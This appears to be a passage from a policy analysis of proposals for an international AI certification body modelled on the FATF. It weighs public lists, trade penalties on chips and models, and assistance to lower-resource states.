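*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar but looser body, also inspired partly by the FATF. The body would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The paper does not settle how to persuade states to join. Three people, including Trager and Ho, worked on both papers, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of the FATF model.

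Other researchers would apply the model to computing power. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Heim and colleagues suggested it for overseeing the companies that rent out AI chips. These cloud companies would check customers' identities and watch for large training runs, much as banks check identities and watch for suspicious payments. *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the comparison from training AI models to their everyday use. It argues that finance contains evasion only because it has international arrangements such as mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group.

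Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes a rule modelled on nuclear treaties, under which states without a certified system for regulating the most advanced AI could not import advanced chips. This would be simpler to enforce than a ban on everything that embodies AI, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

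Wagman (2026), in *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, proposed judging states and companies on outcomes, because detailed technical rules would be obsolete within months. Panels from government and the private sector would judge them, and states and companies that failed would face escalating consequences. Wagman once chaired the FATF's risk group, so this view of the FATF is informed but not detached.

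Two Microsoft employees co-wrote the IAIO proposal, but the company later took a more cautious position. After consulting specialists, including Morse, it concluded in *Global Governance* (2024) that the useful question is which functions AI needs, not which institution to copy. On that view, an AI body could adopt the FATF's reviews without its list.

### What has changed since 2023

Trager and colleagues expected leading AI states to introduce licensing or something close to it within a few years, but a US executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order instead created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

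Elsewhere, governments have mostly made plans. Schwab and colleagues describe an EU commitment to fund its own testing capacity by 2027, an expansion of Canada's institute, and a Singaporean framework that may eventually lead to accrediting testers. None of these requires developers to do anything. Among the 20 jurisdictions, Dubai's financial centre has the most explicit scheme for outside certification, run by its data protection commissioner. For now, the IAIO would find little national licensing to inspect.

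Diplomacy has also been slow. Trager and colleagues hoped governments could agree on the system's structure within six months of a summit. In July 2026 all 193 UN members met at the Global Dialogue, but its mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027.

AI companies have become more willing to accept certification. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating the most capable models. All three want a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access, though they disagree about how much power Washington should have. AI executives have also offered the G7 a common framework for standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for governments and civil society to help write them. A standard written mainly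 by American companies would probably not cover what Kenya or Mozambique needs most.

The proposed licensing threshold is also out of date. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which implies roughly a hundredfold rise since the proposal appeared. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years. If that trend has continued, a model that needed 10²⁴ calculations in 2023 would need about one-fortieth as many now. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing smaller ones that had become dangerous. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold, but each adjustment would require states with different interests to negotiate again.

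### What an uncertified state would lose

The table gives rough estimates for a country like Kenya, which mostly uses AI that foreign companies develop.

| What certified states could withhold | Likely effect | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Small at first, because the country buys few | Smuggling, older chips or rented computing |
| Cloud computing | Large for local AI firms and researchers | Providers from a rival bloc |
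| Leading models | Large for businesses and public services that rely on them | Open models, or a rival bloc's models |
| Markets for AI products | Large for software exporters, small for most others | Hiding which AI went into the product |
| Investment | Uncertain, and worst for start-ups that rely on foreign models | Investors from a rival bloc |

Chips matter less than one might expect because much of the world rents computing power from abroad. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, nearly as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. A government with no large data centres can ignore a chip ban for a while, but a hospital whose software depends on an American model would notice within minutes if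 the model stopped working.

Governments can already impose this kind of penalty. On 12 June 2026 the United States took export-control action over Anthropic's latest models because of cybersecurity concerns, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). Within three days Politico reported that the government might modify the action. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings account of the summits, called it an embargo and argued that it badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI. Such a penalty can therefore hurt the country that imposes it, because foreign customers learn that they need another supplier.

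The proposal describes its import ban in two ways that would have different effects. In one place, Trager and colleagues would require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified state. A Kenyan company that built its software on an American model could then keep selling to Europe even if Kenya were not certified, as long as the United States was. Elsewhere, they would admit only products whose supply chains lie entirely within certified states, which would exclude the same company.

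Either version would be hard to police. A payment arrives from a named bank, but a customs officer can't see which model helped to write a program or design a pump. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out, the EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem by checking products instead of countries. A safe product from a badly regulated country can still enter the EU.

### Why AI companies would not behave like banks

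Banks that avoid grey-listed countries do so largely because their own regulators can punish them for handling dirty money. An AI company faces no such punishment for selling to a country that oversees AI badly. A lax country may even be cheaper to serve, because it doesn't require test results or incident reports. Without government orders, companies are more likely to withhold products from strict countries than from lax ones, which is the opposite of the pressure a list depends on.

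Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks because they know who rents their chips and for how long. In 2023 an American executive order required them to verify foreign customers' identities, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari adds that a customer rejected by one provider can split the work among several others. A company that owns its chips uses no intermediary.

Lawmakers could give cloud companies a reason to treat customers from badly supervised countries as risky, as banks do, by making the companies liable for failing to check a customer who then causes harm. But a company might refuse all small customers from those countries, because careful checks would cost more than their business was worth. Lower-resource states would then have the same problem with cloud services that they have with banks.

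### Open models, smuggled chips and rival blocs

A certified state can cut off access to a model that runs on its own companies' servers, but not to an open model that people have already downloaded. Open models are among the few ways countries without large data centres can build their own AI services. A penalty on Kenya would push its developers towards these models, which no provider can monitor for misuse. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The penalty could therefore leave Kenya with riskier AI than before.

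Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restrictions on access already displace AI use in this way. The evidence is suggestive at best. Open models spread quickly while American chip controls were in force, but they are cheap and convenient and would probably have spread anyway.

Smuggling is easier to document. By December 2025 American prosecutors had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for five data centres of the size that would need a licence under the IAIO plan. Chips that measure their own use could make evasion harder. But Ansari cites estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four, so even if work began now, they would not be in wide use before the early 2030s.

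Rival blocs are probably the biggest obstacle. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, suggests that a few major players could start the system and use trade to draw in the rest. By August 2026 there were two groups of major players. The American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories, while 29 countries had signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither certifies how its members oversee AI, but either could start, and a state that failed one bloc's test could turn to the other for chips and models.

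Requiring certified states to enforce the trade restrictions would make the division worse. If each bloc ran its own scheme and the American bloc certified Kenya, Kenya might have to ban products built on Chinese models, including open models that its developers use for free. It would have to choose a bloc even if both judged its oversight excellent.

Some of the tools needed to enforce the trade restrictions may be built even if the proposal is not adopted. The US State Department is offering grants for a system that would verify the origin of chip shipments, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The system is meant to speed up trusted trade, not to make AI safer, but officials could also use its records to identify shipments to uncertified states.

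The blocs could also cooperate in a more modest way, by accepting test reports from each other's laboratories even if neither accepted the other's judgement of whole countries. National accreditation bodies, which check whether testing laboratories are competent, already recognise one another's work under international arrangements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts membership of these arrangements as a sign that a country can cooperate on AI.

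### Whom the penalty would hit

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel. The most dangerous models are therefore likely to come from these two countries. Certifying a country like Mozambique, or restricting trade with it, would do almost nothing to make American or Chinese models safer.

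Those two countries would also have the most influence over the standard. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, balanced by seats for other states, because powerful states may not join a body they can't influence. But the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing, so it would probably fail the sample standard. The board would then have to refuse a certificate to the country with most of the computing power or rewrite the standard to suit it. When FATF members faced a milder version of this choice, they protected themselves.

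The FATF's record suggests that many of the states failing certification would be African. Commonwealth Lawyers Association (2026) reports that 22 of Africa's 54 states went onto the grey list after the last round of evaluations. Listing them had some justification in finance, because criminals can move money through any country with weak banks. But an AI developer can't easily move a frontier training run to South Sudan, which lacks the chips and the electricity.

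The risk could spread, however. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, and a company that wanted to escape American rules could build a data centre in a small, rich state with lax ones. This is the best argument for eventually certifying every state that hosts large data centres, but it is a much weaker argument for cutting off states that only use AI. Misuse can begin anywhere, and governments can respond to it better if they have access to good models and to the companies that make them.

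### Replies to the fairness objection

Defenders of certification could reply that duties should depend on a state's role. A state with leading developers would have to license and test their models. A state with large data centres would have to know who was using them. A state that mainly uses AI would need only a contact point for incidents, some control over what its public services buy, and the right to receive test results.

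The IAIO plan already allows for something like this. A country with no advanced developers and no large data centres would have nothing to license, so it could pass a short law and get its certificate with little effort. But nobody in Mozambique would learn to test a model or investigate an incident that way. Letting the IAIO monitor a state's companies could likewise make AI safer there without leaving any new expertise in the government. Both measures are sensible for keeping poor states in the market, but they would do little to build those states' regulatory capacity.

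Another reply is that states should get help before they can be listed. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes training and knowledge sharing for developing countries, modelled on the assistance programmes of WHO and the World Trade Organization. It also proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. One model for these funds is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The FATF's observation year also came with a promise of support, but that did not guarantee enough money. A stricter rule would bar the review body from listing a lower-resource state until two years after donors had paid for the main items in the state's plan, so that it had time to use the money.

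Aviation shows that such help can work, but that trust can take longer. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries trained officials there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. Kyrgyzstan resolved the safety concern that ICAO had flagged, but its airlines stayed on the EU's list until June 2026.

Finally, reviewers could start with powerful states. The FATF has moved in this direction, and its February 2026 plenary discussed the evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF 2026). An AI body could go further and list no state until it had published reviews of the states with, say, 90% of the world's advanced computing power. At present that would mean the United States and China. Either could block the system by refusing a review, but a system without them would leave out most of the danger anyway. Wagman also considers an understanding between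 the two essential, though not enough without a broader coalition such as the G20.

### Three designs compared

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the precedents in health, finance and aviation. All three designs assume the same reviews and the same published reports.

| | Assistance only | Public list | Trade penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Health reviews | The grey list | Flight restrictions |
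| New laws | Slow and uneven | Fast | Fast where the state needs the trade |
| Trained staff | Good where donors pay for years | Some, mostly where help comes too | Some, unless outside monitors replace them |
| Safer frontier models | Little effect | Possible, if developers' home states fear embarrassment | Strong in theory, but those states control the penalty |
| Cost to poorer users | Almost none | Probably modest | Loss of models, cloud services and markets |
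| Honesty about incidents | Easiest to encourage | Harder | Hardest |
| Rival blocs | Can work in both | Each may dismiss the other's list | Likely to divide trade further |
| Earliest realistic start | Now | Once states agree on a standard | For chips, once tracking works |

Assistance without a list is the best place to start for lower-resource states. They have little power over the models that cause the most concern, and they need trained people more than a reason to pass another law. The weakness of this design in the health reviews was that most countries wrote plans that nobody fully funded. Donors should therefore face scrutiny too. Each published report could state what help the country asked for, who promised it and how much arrived.

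A public list makes more sense for states that host leading developers or large data centres, because these states have the resources to fix their faults and those faults endanger people elsewhere. The list could name governments that refused a review, ignored foreign requests for incident records or let developers withhold test results from other countries. It would put little direct pressure on the United States or China, but it would give smaller governments specific demands to make in trade talks and purchasing contracts.

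Trade penalties should be much narrower than in the 2023 plan. The strongest case is for restricting large chip shipments to a state that won't let anyone check who uses its biggest data centres. This would target a physical product, affect few ordinary users and address a real danger. Cutting a poor country off from models because its ministry has no testers would hurt hospitals and small firms, and push them towards systems that are even harder to supervise.

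The designs could also be used in sequence. A review body could offer funded assistance to 20 lower-resource states for five years, then count how many testers and incident staff were still in their jobs. If most of the money had arrived but the teams had not lasted, pressure would be worth trying, starting with a public list of the governments that took the money and let the teams dissolve.
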